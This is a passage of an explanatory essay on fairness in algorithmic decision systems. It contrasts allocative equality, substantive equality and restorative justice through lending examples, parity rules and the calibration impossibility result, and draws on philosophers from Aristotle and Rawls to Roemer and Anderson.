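# Allocative Equality, Substantive Equality and Restorative Justice in Decision Systems

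## What a decision system can make equal

Allocative equality, substantive equality and restorative justice are three standards for judging whether a decision system treats groups fairly. A decision system is a rule, usually run by software, for deciding who receives a benefit, such as a loan, a job, a kidney or a subsidy, or a burden. The standards differ on what the system should make equal.

A lender choosing among applicants from two groups with different average credit scores could have one of three aims. It could approve both groups at the same rate. It could lend in whatever pattern brings the two groups' later circumstances closer together. Or it could try to redress a past wrong. If the lower scores result from such a wrong, say a long period in which banks refused to serve the applicants' parents, the group with lower scores is still owed redress, and lending may be one way to provide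 it. The same set of loans will not usually achieve all three aims. Equal approval rates may leave the difference in scores unchanged, and a lender can close that difference without anyone taking responsibility for the wrong.

### The working vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens from those that supply information or carry out a task, such as search engines and face recognition. The debate over the three standards is about the first kind.

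An allocating system often uses a *score*, a number that summarizes what the decision-maker knows about a person and stands for something the decision-maker cares about, which in lending is the likelihood of repaying. A credit score is also part of the person's circumstances, because the next lender will see it too. The *threshold* is the score a person needs for approval, and a lender may set one threshold for everybody or a different one for each group. A *group* is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, by which someone wants to compare the system's decisions.

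Three rates describe what happens to a group. Its *base rate* is the share of its members who would have the outcome the score predicts, in this case repaying the loan. Its *selection rate* is the share the lender approves. Its *true positive rate* is the share approved among those who would repay. The true positive rate is hard to measure because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

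When base rates differ, equalising one of these quantities generally leaves others unequal, and the maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not determine which to equalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dispute over software that predicts reoffending. Both sides could appeal to the maxim because they disagreed about which similarity mattered.

*Feedback* is the effect of decisions on the population that later decisions will be about. For example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score for the next application, and defaulting lowers it. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predictive policing. A model forecasts where crime will occur, and the police act on the forecast, which changes the crime they discover in each community. The model's error rates can then diverge between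 communities, even if they were close at first.

### States and returns

The distinction between a person's circumstances and the benefit they receive from decisions hardly matters in a single decision, but it matters when there is feedback. Researchers who study decisions in sequence call the circumstances the *state* and the accumulated benefit the *return*.

Chi and colleagues set this out in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions. At each step a person is in some state, in practice a list of features such as income or credit score. The system takes an action, which yields a reward and moves the person, with some probability, to a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward and γ is between zero and one.

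Suppose two borrowers get the same loan on the same terms. One keeps her job, repays, and ends with a higher score, while the other loses his job and defaults. If the reward is the use of the money, they have had the same return, but their states have moved apart. Now suppose a lender makes a special effort to lend to people in the lower-scoring group who are likely to repay. It gives people unequal returns, but it may bring the groups' states closer together. Someone who wants equal returns and someone who wants equal states will judge that lender in opposite ways, even if they agree on the facts. Much of the dispute over fair decision systems is likewise about what should be equal.

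Equal returns and similar states are still connected. Chi and colleagues describe an extreme case with only two states, one that always gives a reward and one that never does, where no action can move anybody between them. If one group starts in the rewarding state and the other in the empty one, no policy can equalise their returns. In less extreme cases, they look for a policy under which the two groups pass through similar states over time. Their method treats similar states as a means to equal returns, while a believer in substantive equality treats them as the goal.

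For equal returns to be a plausible standard of fairness between groups, the reward must also measure a benefit that the groups' members receive. Chi and colleagues suggest that in a system that recommends films or products, the reward could be the user's satisfaction. For predictive policing, they suggest the ratio of crimes that officers discover to crimes that the model predicted. If two neighbourhoods have equal ratios, the forecasts are equally well aimed in both, but that does not obviously benefit the residents of either.

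### Where the contrast comes from

The three-way contrast in this form is recent. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, describe earlier work on fair sequential decisions, including that of Chi and colleagues, as "emphasizing allocative equality". Their own rule limits the difference between two groups' average scores after the decisions have taken effect. They place it under restorative justice and substantive equality because it concerns states, not outcomes, and obliges the decision-maker to invest in the group with the lower average. They cite *Algorithmic reparation* (2021), by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang, for the restorative label. That paper gave its name to the proposal that decision systems should redress historical injustice instead of treating groups neutrally. They cite *A moral framework for understanding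 fair ML through economic models of equality of opportunity* (2019), by Hoda Heidari and colleagues, for the substantive label.

Jabbari and Wang assign these labels with little argument, in a paper that is mostly theorems. Their distinction between returns and states is clear, but their grouping of two ideals under "states" is more open to question. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, divide the field differently, using Aristotle's contrast between distributive and corrective justice. Distributive justice shares out goods among many people, while corrective justice holds between a wrongdoer and a victim and restores the victim to the position they were in before the wrong. In their example, a music school acts correctively if it admits a student it wrongly rejected in the past, and distributively if it shares out this year's places among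 this year's applicants. They find that research on algorithmic fairness has largely pursued the distributive aim.

In Aristotle's division between distributive and corrective justice, allocative and substantive equality are both distributive. Both concern how advantages should be spread across a population, but allocative equality compares what people are given, such as loans, while substantive equality compares how their lives go. Restorative justice differs from both because it starts from something one party did to another.

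### Three terms with other meanings

"Allocative equality" is not a settled term in political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) divides the field into distributive equality, the view that people should have equal shares of some good, and relational equality, the view that they should stand to one another as equals, without hierarchy or domination. The nearest established phrase to "allocative equality" is neither of these but John Rawls's "allocative justice", which *Allocative justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) explains as the problem of dividing a given collection of goods among definite individuals whose desires and needs are known. A rich woman choosing which charities to name in her will faces that problem. Rawls used the term to contrast this problem with the subject of his own theory, the justice of the basic institutions under which people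 produce and acquire goods, though he often used "distribution" and "allocation" interchangeably. A lender's problem resembles the will only for a single round of applications, because the loans change both the borrowers and what they need.

"Equality of opportunity" is the most misleading of the three terms. In machine learning it means a narrow statistical rule that the true positive rate must be the same in each group. In lending, for example, applicants who would repay a loan must have the same chance of approval whichever group they come from. In philosophy it covers a family of doctrines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges them from formal to substantive, according to how many influences on a person's success they rule out as unfair. Its example is a university admissions committee whose members all say they support equality of opportunity but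 disagree about what it requires. One member thinks opportunity is equal once nobody discriminates by race or sex. A second also wants to end the preference for children of alumni. Others want the committee to allow for the social disadvantages that left some candidates less qualified.

The same entry distinguishes equality of opportunity as a constraint on how selectors choose from equality of opportunity as a condition of society as a whole, such as one where social class holds nobody back. The machine-learning rule is a constraint on selection. A lender can satisfy it fully even if far fewer people in one group could repay a loan, and that disparity may be what a philosopher using the same phrase objects to.

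The term "restorative justice" comes from responses to crime. The American criminologist Howard Zehr pioneered the modern idea, in which victims and offenders talk, the offender takes responsibility for the harm, and together they look for a way to repair it. A lender's software involves no such dialogue or admission of responsibility. In work on decision systems, the phrase mostly means something closer to reparations, a transfer or advantage given to people who have suffered a wrong at the expense of those held responsible for it. Whether loans and job offers can repair a wrong without that acknowledgement remains an open question.

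### Misfortune and wrong

Substantive and restorative claims often point the same way, because groups that have suffered great wrongs are often poor. Two cases pull them apart.

In the first, a drought strikes the district where one group of farmers lives and spares the district of another. The harvest fails, the farmers miss payments, and their credit scores fall. Substantive equality gives a reason to lend to them on easier terms, since their chances are now worse than their neighbours' and a loan could restore those chances. Restorative justice gives no such reason, because nobody caused their loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* distinguishes compensation, which makes up for a loss whatever its cause, from reparations, to which only wrongdoing creates a right. An insured person, for example, has a right to compensation for a loss that was nobody's fault.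 If it came out that officials had diverted the river, or had kept relief from the district because of who lived there, the farmers would be just as poor as before but would have a new claim on a particular party.

In the second case, a government seizes a group's property and imprisons its members. They are released with nothing and rebuild, and a generation later their average score equals everybody else's. Substantive equality then gives no reason to act, because there is no gap left to close, but the group still has a restorative claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person with a right to reparations may be better off than others, and that a person who is worse off may have no such right. Full repair puts the victims in the position they would have reached without the wrong, which can be above, below or level with that of their neighbours.

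Victims who prosper after an injury might have prospered more, or sooner, without it, so their prosperity does not prove that the injury has healed. The encyclopedia entry adds that people do not lose their claim merely because they were resilient enough to recover without help. It also interprets John Locke, an early theorist of reparations, as allowing for a debt that is not material. A violation of rights can damage a victim's standing and self-respect, and the wrongdoer may then also owe an admission and an apology.

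The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War. The encyclopedia article *Japanese American Redress Movement* says that by the 1960s growing numbers of them and their children had joined the middle class, and that their success made redress look unnecessary and unwise. But a sense of injustice remained. In 1988 Congress passed a law that apologised and authorised $20,000 for each internee still alive on the date of enactment. *Japanese-Americans*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that about half had died by then. A policy based on how the group was doing in 1988 would have had little reason to pay the survivors.

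The hard cases involve groups that are both poor and wronged. *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), a set of course notes from Pomona College, asks whether reparations should go only to those descendants of American slaves who are poor, or to all of them however wealthy. The notes connect this choice to two reasons for paying. The forward-looking reason is that payments would improve people's lives, and the backward-looking reason is that people have a claim to them for past wrongs. The two are easy to confuse when they favour the same recipients, but they support different decisions about a wealthy descendant and about a poor applicant whom nobody wronged.

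By the same test, Jabbari and Wang's limit on the score gap is a rule of substantive equality. It would bind after the drought, if the gap were large enough, but not in the case of the prosperous victims, because it depends only on scores, regardless of how they arose. It serves restorative justice only where a wrong caused the gap and the party closing it is the one that owes redress.

Defenders of allocative equality consider a system fair when it distributes its decisions, errors or benefits equally between groups. Defenders of substantive equality consider a system fair when it helps make people's real circumstances and chances equal, even if that means treating groups differently. Defenders of restorative justice think a system should help repair a past wrong and its effects for those who suffered it, with those responsible bearing the burden, whether or not the victims are now worse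 off than others.

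## The case for equal allocation

The argument for allocative equality starts from Aristotle's observation in *Politics* that everybody thinks justice is some sort of equality and agrees that equals ought to have equality. He adds that this leaves open the question of what should be equal. Anyone who designs a decision system has to answer that question and say which applicants count as equals.

Under formal equality of opportunity, applicants count as equals when they are equally qualified. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a rule for filling positions under which anyone may apply, the best qualified applicant gets the post, and attributes unrelated to qualification play no part. The ideal is a fair contest at the moment of decision, regardless of how applicants acquired their qualifications.

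In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) considers how to divide a stock of goods rather than how to fill a post. In his problem of allocative justice, the recipients did not produce the goods and are not already cooperating with one another, so nobody has a prior claim. Allocating donated kidneys is about as close as real decision systems come to this problem. Because there are no prior claims, Rawls thinks it natural to allocate the goods by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction, rather than equally. Justice then "becomes a kind of efficiency, unless equality is preferred". Anyone who prefers equality therefore has to give a reason, and the best reasons concern the decision-maker more than the goods.

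### What each rule holds equal

The simplest rule gives everyone the same amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* calls the general doctrine strict egalitarianism, which requires equal material goods for all members of society. An agency can divide a subsidy this way, but not a kidney or a job. Most rules for decision systems therefore equalise the share of each group that receives a favourable decision.

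In the formulas below, D = 1 means the system selects a person, Y = 1 means the person would succeed (for instance, by repaying a loan), G is the person's group (a or b), and P is probability.

| Rule | Formula | What it holds equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | R/n each, for a stock R and n people | The amount each person receives |
| Equal selection rates | P(D=1 given G=a) = P(D=1 given G=b) | The chance of selection |
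| Equal true positive rates | P(D=1 given Y=1, G=a) = P(D=1 given Y=1, G=b) | The chance of selection for people who would succeed |
| Equal error rates | The line above, and P(D=1 given Y=0, G=a) = P(D=1 given Y=0, G=b) | The chance of a mistake, for people who would succeed and for people who would fail |

The second half of the last rule concerns the *false positive rate*, the share selected among those who would fail. A conditional version of equal selection rates compares only applicants who match on chosen attributes such as education and experience.

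Rawls's discussion of criminal trials helps explain why a lender might equalise errors. A trial has a right outcome, which is to convict the defendant only if he is guilty, but no procedure is sure to reach it. Lending has the same structure, since an applicant either would or would not repay and the lender cannot know which. Mistakes are therefore certain, and the last rule in the table spreads them evenly between the groups.

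### Decisions in sequence

When decisions repeat over many rounds, a single approval rate no longer captures what a group has received, so researchers model the decisions as a Markov decision process and compare returns. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) does this for lending, with separate rewards for the bank and the applicant. The bank's reward is its profit minus a penalty for risk. The applicant's reward is one if the bank offers a loan and zero otherwise.

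In the model, the bank describes each applicant by two counts, one of repayments and one of defaults. A refusal also adds something to the default count, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and end up less able to repay. The bank maximises its own reward, but applicants in the two groups must have equal returns on average.

Wen and colleagues call this rule demographic parity. Chi and colleagues gave it the name return parity and wrote it with a tolerance:

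|η_a − η_b| ≤ ε

Here η_a and η_b are the two groups' average returns, and ε is the largest difference allowed between them. In their version, the decision-maker maximises a weighted sum of the same returns it must keep within ε of each other, so there is no separate profit.

Whether any policy can meet the rule depends on what counts as a benefit. Wen and colleagues prove that if the benefit depends only on the decision, such as getting an offer, some policy always meets the rule, because the bank can approve everyone with the same probability, whatever their record. If the benefit also depends on the person's state, there may be no such policy. Chi and colleagues trace the gap in returns to three possible sources: the groups get different rewards in the same state, the system follows different policies for them, or they spend their time in different states. If the first two are absent,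 making the groups' states alike guarantees equal returns.

Wen and colleagues also simulated the bank, using credit-score data and treating white applicants as the majority group. They allowed a gap in average benefit of up to 0.10. A bank that ignored race earned a reward of 10.43 and left a gap of 0.42. A bank that applied the parity rule but assumed its loans did not affect later applicants earned 10.41 and exceeded the limit with a gap of 0.14. Accounting for this feedback brought the gap down to 0.10 at a reward of 10.40, about 0.3 per cent below the race-blind bank. Approving everyone with equal probability closed the gap completely but reduced the reward by about 4 per cent. The simulation shows that ignoring feedback can break the parity rule. These losses are small, but they do not show how much a real bank would lose, because the researchers chose several parameters by intuition,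 including the harm a refusal does.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, propose maximising the return of the worst-off group instead of equalising returns. Under any policy with equal returns, every group gets the same amount. The policy that is best for the worst-off group gives that group at least this amount, and therefore every other group at least this amount too. No group loses by the switch, which matters for the later question of levelling down. They also point out that equality by race and equality by sex do not guarantee equality for, say, Black women. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and someone has to decide which to check.

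### Why equalise the decision

A decision-maker controls little beyond its own decisions. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that when somebody gets too large a share, the person who hands it out acts unjustly, rather than the person who takes it, because the act originates with the one who hands it out. He also separates injustice from misadventure, an injury that happens contrary to reasonable expectation. A lender that turns down a sound applicant because of her race must answer for that decision. If another borrower defaults because his factory closes and he loses his job, his credit score is ruined and the lender is left with a bad debt, but it would be odd to call the loan unfair. A standard based on people's later circumstances holds the lender partly responsible for the factory's closure.

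Decisions are also easy to check under some of the rules. Anyone with a list of applicants, their groups and the results can quickly work out selection rates. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan et al., 2025) explains that checking for equal selection rates doesn't require knowing how anyone would have performed, but checking for equal true positive rates does, and there is no record of this for rejected applicants. In fraud detection, one of the paper's examples, a bank investigates the transactions it flags and learns little about the rest unless it checks some at random or customers report a fraud. A lender could run a similar check by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on those who defaulted. An auditor can therefore check equal shares and equal selection rates on the day of the decision, but can at best partly check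 error rates that soon.

The measures divide the same way on whether they need forecasts. A lender may use predictions to choose among applicants, but checking whether its selection rates are equal requires none. The true positive rate depends on one future fact about each person, whether they would repay this loan. Return parity depends on how every loan and refusal affects later applications, and Wen and colleagues had no records over time from which to estimate those effects. Anyone who defends equal allocation because it needs no forecast should therefore be wary of return parity, even though it naturally extends the idea to repeated decisions.

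Another argument for equal allocation rests on the applicant's own claim. Rawls holds that positions must be open to all, even if closing some would make everyone better off, because the people shut out would have a just complaint. An applicant who would repay a loan has much the same complaint if a lender refuses her as part of a plan to make two groups more equal in ten years' time. The plan may eventually help her, but she is still refused a loan she could have repaid.

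This argument fits equal true positive rates better than equal selection rates. Cimpean and colleagues warn that an employer can meet equal selection rates by hiring under-qualified women, and then cite their poor results as a reason to hire more men. That does nothing for the qualified women it passed over. Equal true positive rates concern the people who would succeed, though they still don't guarantee a loan to any particular member of the group.

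The remaining argument rests on distrust of powerful institutions. Aristotle writes that people let "rational principle" rule rather than a man, because a man rules in his own interest and becomes a tyrant. A bank or a welfare agency with discretion over how to improve people's lives could defend almost any refusal by pointing to benefits that nobody can check for years. A fixed parity rule gives it less discretion. There is some evidence that discretion can lead to unequal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness cites a 2019 study by Alex Albright of judges who could depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation for Black defendants than for white ones.

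Aristotle also saw a drawback to fixed rules. Laws are written in general terms and give the wrong result in some cases, so he wanted equity to correct them, like the soft lead rule that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone. But this correction gives decision-makers back the discretion that fixed rules remove.

### When the rules conflict

None of this settles which parity rule a system should follow, and a decision-maker usually cannot follow them all. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending and that many American states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another measure it treated the two groups equally, since Black and white defendants with the same score were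 equally likely to reoffend. Both findings were true, and researchers including Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova then proved that such conflicts are nearly always unavoidable.

The measure on which COMPAS did well is a form of *calibration*, which requires that people with the same score succeed at the same rate regardless of group. The impossibility result is that when base rates differ, no score can be calibrated and also have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. An invented example illustrates why. A lender uses a yes-or-no score, and half of group a would repay, but only a fifth of group b.

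| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Repay, among the approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Would repay, among the refused | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 6% |

The lender makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, and in each it approves 20 per cent of the people who would default. But group b contains many more such people, so they make up half of its approved list. An approved applicant therefore has a 50 per cent chance of repaying in group b, compared with 80 per cent in the other group. The lender also approves 32 per cent of applicants in group b and 50 per cent in the other group.

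The general proof takes one line of algebra. Write p for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Among approved applicants, the number who repay for each one who defaults is

(t / f) × (p / (1 − p))

which gives four in group a and one in group b. Equal error rates make the first factor the same for both groups, but different base rates make the second factor different, so the products differ. The exception is f = 0, when the lender approves nobody who would default. Among refused applicants the first factor becomes (1 − t)/(1 − f), and there the exception is t = 1, when the lender refuses nobody who would repay. A lender that makes neither mistake predicts perfectly.

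The lender could make approval mean the same thing in both groups by being stricter with group b. Suppose it approves only 15 of that group, 12 of whom would repay. Then 80 per cent of approved applicants in each group would repay, but the lender would refuse 8 of the 20 good borrowers in group b, or 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in group a. ProPublica objected to this pattern, in which low-risk people are misjudged more often if they belong to the group with the worse average.

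Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because a score that is stronger evidence for one group than for another treats people differently based on their group. Lily Hu replies that any imperfect score calibrated for Black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people. If she is right, the score does not mean the same thing for everyone.

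Others make the choice depend on how much harm an error does. A mistaken high-risk score is a serious wrong if it sends someone to jail, but much less of one if it gets them extra help. Robert Long argues that a decision-maker should give equal weight to the harm errors do to each group, which may require different thresholds if the same mistake hurts one group more. Deborah Hellman treats an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of unfairness but not proof of it, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. For example, the lender in the table has the same error rates for both groups, but it makes 10 mistaken approvals and 10 mistaken refusals in group a, and 16 and 4 in group b.

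Fabian Beigang proposes comparing only matched pairs, people alike in every respect except the trait in question, and asking whether both measures can hold among them. This requires matching people on everything else without also matching them on the trait, which Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt is possible for traits such as sex. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, matching people on a mathematics degree already partly matches them on sex.

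Hu and Ben Green deny that fairness is impossible just because statistical measures of it conflict. Green's solution is to look beyond the single decision, which is part of the case for substantive equality. Defenders of equal allocation can accept some of this. The conflict means that allocative equality is not a single neutral standard, and it leaves the choice of rule to the institution the rule was meant to restrain. But a legislature can still choose the rule in advance and hold every lender to it.

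### Unequal starting points

A more basic objection is that equal allocation ignores why applicants differ. Suppose group b's base rate is low because banks refused to serve its members' parents. The lender in the table still approves 50 people from one group and 32 from the other, even though its error rates are equal. *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (2021) raises the objection against a related standard, which defines equal treatment as blindness to group differences. That standard permits models that compound existing disadvantage, and using such models to advance racial justice often requires taking race into account. Parity rules do not require blindness, since a lender may need a separate threshold for each group to meet them. But equal true positive rates and equal error rates both take as given who would repay, so they pass on the effects of whatever made the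 groups unequal. Equal selection rates give both groups the same approval rate despite that difference, but their long-run effect on the groups is a separate question.

Defenders of equal allocation answer that other institutions should correct unequal starting points. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same chance of a position. Kuppler and colleagues note that this would take massive redistribution to offset differences between families. No lender could manage that, but a legislature can try through schools and taxes, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. Rawls seems to support this division of labour. He thinks it is a mistake to require every transaction to be just when viewed in isolation, and would instead judge how a society's main institutions are arranged.

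But Rawls holds that a fair procedure for distributing goods exists only against a background of just institutions. Similarly, if people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because of the conditions under which they bet. Where schools and courts have failed group b, a lender can say that putting this right is someone else's job, but not that the resulting pattern of loans is fair. Rawls's advice about single transactions also counts as much against demanding parity in each round of lending as against demanding that lenders repair society.

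Kuppler and colleagues ask whether the parity rules express any theory of distributive justice. They compare the rules with egalitarianism, desert, sufficiency, priority for the worst off and equality of opportunity. They find only two links, both of which they criticize, and judge the connection weak.

The first link is between error-rate rules and equality of opportunity. Equal true positive rates give equally qualified people the same chance of a correct prediction. But the rule also allows the system to make more mistakes about people who would succeed than about people who would fail, as long as it does so equally in each group. One objection is that qualification may entitle someone to a job, but not to fewer mistakes. Those who raise it would prefer the same probability of error for every individual.

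Equal selection rates are also linked to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities due to luck are unjust. The rule treats group membership as a matter of luck and stops it from affecting the decision. That makes sense when a benefit should depend on what people are responsible for, but it can go badly wrong when the benefit should go to those in need. For example, an employment agency might assign training to people it predicts will stay unemployed. If employers discriminate against women, women are more likely to stay unemployed and need more of the training, but equal selection rates would give them only the same chance of it as men.

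They conclude that meeting a parity rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for distributive justice, apart from the luck-egalitarian case. They propose making predictions as accurate as possible, even where those predictions reflect injustice, and addressing the moral questions in the rule that turns predictions into benefits. For the employment agency this is plainly better than parity, but they acknowledge that it depends on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker". They also set aside procedural justice, although the strongest arguments for equal allocation are largely procedural, namely that outsiders can check the decisions and the institution has less room to favour whom it likes. Those arguments are most convincing where nobody has reason to assume benevolence, as with a profit-seeking lender, and least convincing where an agency exists to help the people who need it most.

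## The case for substantive equality

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which warriors have great prestige and need great physical strength. For a long time, they came only from wealthy families. Reformers then open the job to everyone and choose warriors by a test of strength, but nearly all of them still come from wealthy families because everyone else is too poor to eat properly. The wealthy reply that they reject people for being weak, not poor, and that it is just bad luck that the poor are weak. Williams thought most people would find this reply feeble, even cynical. On his account, opportunity is equal only if people from every section of society have an equal chance of passing the test, not just an equal right to take it.

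The test may be perfectly accurate. In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) quote the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who says that the warriors' children really are the most likely to become the best warriors. Likewise, a lender with perfect foresight would escape the impossibility result but could still lend mostly to people whose parents had always been able to borrow.

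The best reason for looking past the decision itself is that a small early lead can grow over several rounds, even if every round is fair. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a "before" problem, in which families turn money into qualifications ahead of a contest, and an "after" problem, in which the winners get training and experience that help them win the next one. Feedback has the same effect in lending.

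### How much of a person's start to correct

Theories of substantive equality of opportunity differ over which disadvantages to remove. G. A. Cohen, in *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), orders them by how many obstacles they remove. What he calls bourgeois equality of opportunity removes barriers of status, both legal ones such as serfdom and informal ones such as prejudice based on skin colour. Williams's reformers removed roughly these barriers. Left-liberal equality of opportunity also removes the disadvantages of birth and upbringing. Socialist equality of opportunity removes the disadvantage of having less natural talent as well, so that the remaining differences reflect only people's choices.

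Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is a left-liberal principle. In the warrior society, it would require feeding the poor. Rawls thought that nobody deserves their social starting point or their natural talents, but fair opportunity corrects only for the starting point. His difference principle addresses the remaining inequalities by allowing them only if they benefit the least advantaged. Fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle, and basic liberties take priority over both.

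Luck egalitarians extend the argument from upbringing to talent, since talent is just as much a matter of luck. They distinguish *brute luck*, which befalls people whatever they do, from *option luck*, the result of gambles they chose to take, and hold that only inequalities due to option luck are fair. A well-fed child with a slight build therefore has a complaint in the warrior society too. Attaching fewer rewards to being a warrior would be a better remedy than making her one.

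The economist John Roemer turned this idea into a rule that a government could apply. It first lists the circumstances for which it will not hold people responsible, such as parental income, and divides the population into *types* that share the same circumstances. It then judges each person's effort against others of the same type. If F_t is the distribution of effort within type t, someone who exerts effort e has the rank π = F_t(e), the share of their type who try no harder. Write v_t(π) for how well a member of type t at that rank fares. Opportunity is equal when

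v_s(π) = v_t(π) for all types s and t, and every rank π from 0 to 1

Suppose a lender measures effort by last year's savings. A tenant's daughter who saved $2,000 might have saved more than 80 per cent of tenants' children, while a homeowner's son who saved the same amount might have saved more than only 20 per cent of homeowners' children. Under Roemer's rule, she should fare as well as a homeowner's child at the 80th percentile, who may have saved $9,000. Roemer compares ranks within each group because homeowners' children find saving easier, and he counts that advantage as circumstance rather than effort.

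Exact equality at every rank is rarely possible, and a government could achieve it by making the lucky types worse off. Roemer therefore recommends the policy φ that maximises

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π, φ) dπ

At each rank, this takes the type that fares worst and then averages over the ranks.

If "faring well" just means getting the loan, the rule becomes equal selection rates, one of the parity rules. A lender that approves everyone above the 70th percentile of their type approves 30 per cent of every type. The two rules differ only when "faring well" refers to a later outcome, such as whether the borrower still has a business in ten years, and the lender then has to know how its loans affect people.

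The standard objection is that nobody can separate effort from circumstance. Roemer avoids separating them person by person, but his rule counts everything missing from the list of circumstances as effort. If the list omits a parent's illness, a daughter who spent her savings on nursing care looks like someone who didn't try. Adding circumstances helps, but it divides people into more and smaller types, until a person's rank within a type means very little. Rawls doubted that the separation was possible even in principle, because he thought the willingness to make an effort itself depends on a happy family and social background.

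This is a good reason not to treat the ranks as a measure of what people deserve, but a weaker reason to go back to a common threshold. Judging everybody by the same savings figure is Roemer's rule with only one type, so it makes the same mistake on a larger scale by counting the effects of every circumstance as effort.

Amartya Sen raised a different problem in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, which is that people with the same resources can lead very different lives. Someone who uses a wheelchair needs more money than someone who doesn't to get around equally well, so with equal incomes they can't do the same things. Sen concluded that equality should concern *capabilities*, the things people are really able to do and be. If two shopkeepers borrow the same sum on the same terms, the bank has treated them equally, but the loan does less for one of them if she pays far more for insurance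 because of where her shop is. Equalising credit scores wouldn't ensure equal capabilities either, since a score is only a rough sign of what a person can do.

### Hierarchy and low status

Lawyers turned to substantive equality because they were dissatisfied with the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who would replace the maxim with a "substantive test of historical disadvantage". The test is whether an inequality is an instance of a social hierarchy, such as the ranking of men above women or white people above Black people. Treating two applicants with the same score alike would therefore not satisfy the test if the scoring keeps a subordinate group subordinate.

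MacKinnon's test also divides supporters of substantive equality. A luck egalitarian would help farmers whose credit scores fell because of a drought. Under MacKinnon's test, because bad weather is not a hierarchy, those farmers have a claim only if the drought hit them harder because of their group's low position.

In *Substantive Equality Revisited* (2016), Sandra Fredman defines substantive equality by four aims instead of one test. A law or policy should redress disadvantage; counter stigma, stereotyping and violence; give people a voice; and accommodate difference by changing institutions rather than expecting people to conform. She wants to pursue the aims together because a measure can serve one and damage another. For instance, a subsidy paid only to mothers relieves poverty but may reinforce the idea that childcare is women's work.

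MacKinnon replied that hierarchy is the core of inequality and that Fredman's list does not treat it that way. Fredman answered that no single principle captures everything that makes people unequal. For someone designing a benefits system, MacKinnon's approach is better for deciding whether there is an injustice. Fredman's aims are more useful after that, because the designer can use them to identify a programme that pays people fairly but humiliates them in the process.

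The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar argument in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), which attacked luck egalitarianism. In her view, a state that refuses to help the disadvantaged blames them for their misfortune, and one that compensates them for being less able than others expresses contempt for them. She defended relational equality instead, and thought its point was to end oppression.

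Anderson's account of equality still requires material things. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Marilyn Zhang (2022) lists the capabilities Anderson thinks everyone needs: food and shelter as a human being, an adequate education as a participant in the economy, and equal voting rights as a citizen. Nobody needs to be good at cards, because a person's standing should not depend on it. Above this minimum, unequal shares are unjust only if they let some people dominate or look down on others.

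A system can meet every parity rule and still be unjust by the standard of relational equality. Los Angeles County uses an algorithm to decide which homeless people get housing, and there isn't enough for all of them. A lottery would give everybody the same chance, but Zhang points out that it would still leave some people without housing, which they need to stand as equals. She sees more housing as the remedy.

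*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) describes three kinds of hierarchy that Anderson opposes. In a hierarchy of esteem, society stigmatises some groups and honours others. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some people's interests less weight. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to the arbitrary, unaccountable power of others. A welfare agency that uses software to cut off benefits, gives no reasons and hears no appeals dominates its claimants even if its error rate is the same for every group.

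### Turning theories into procedures

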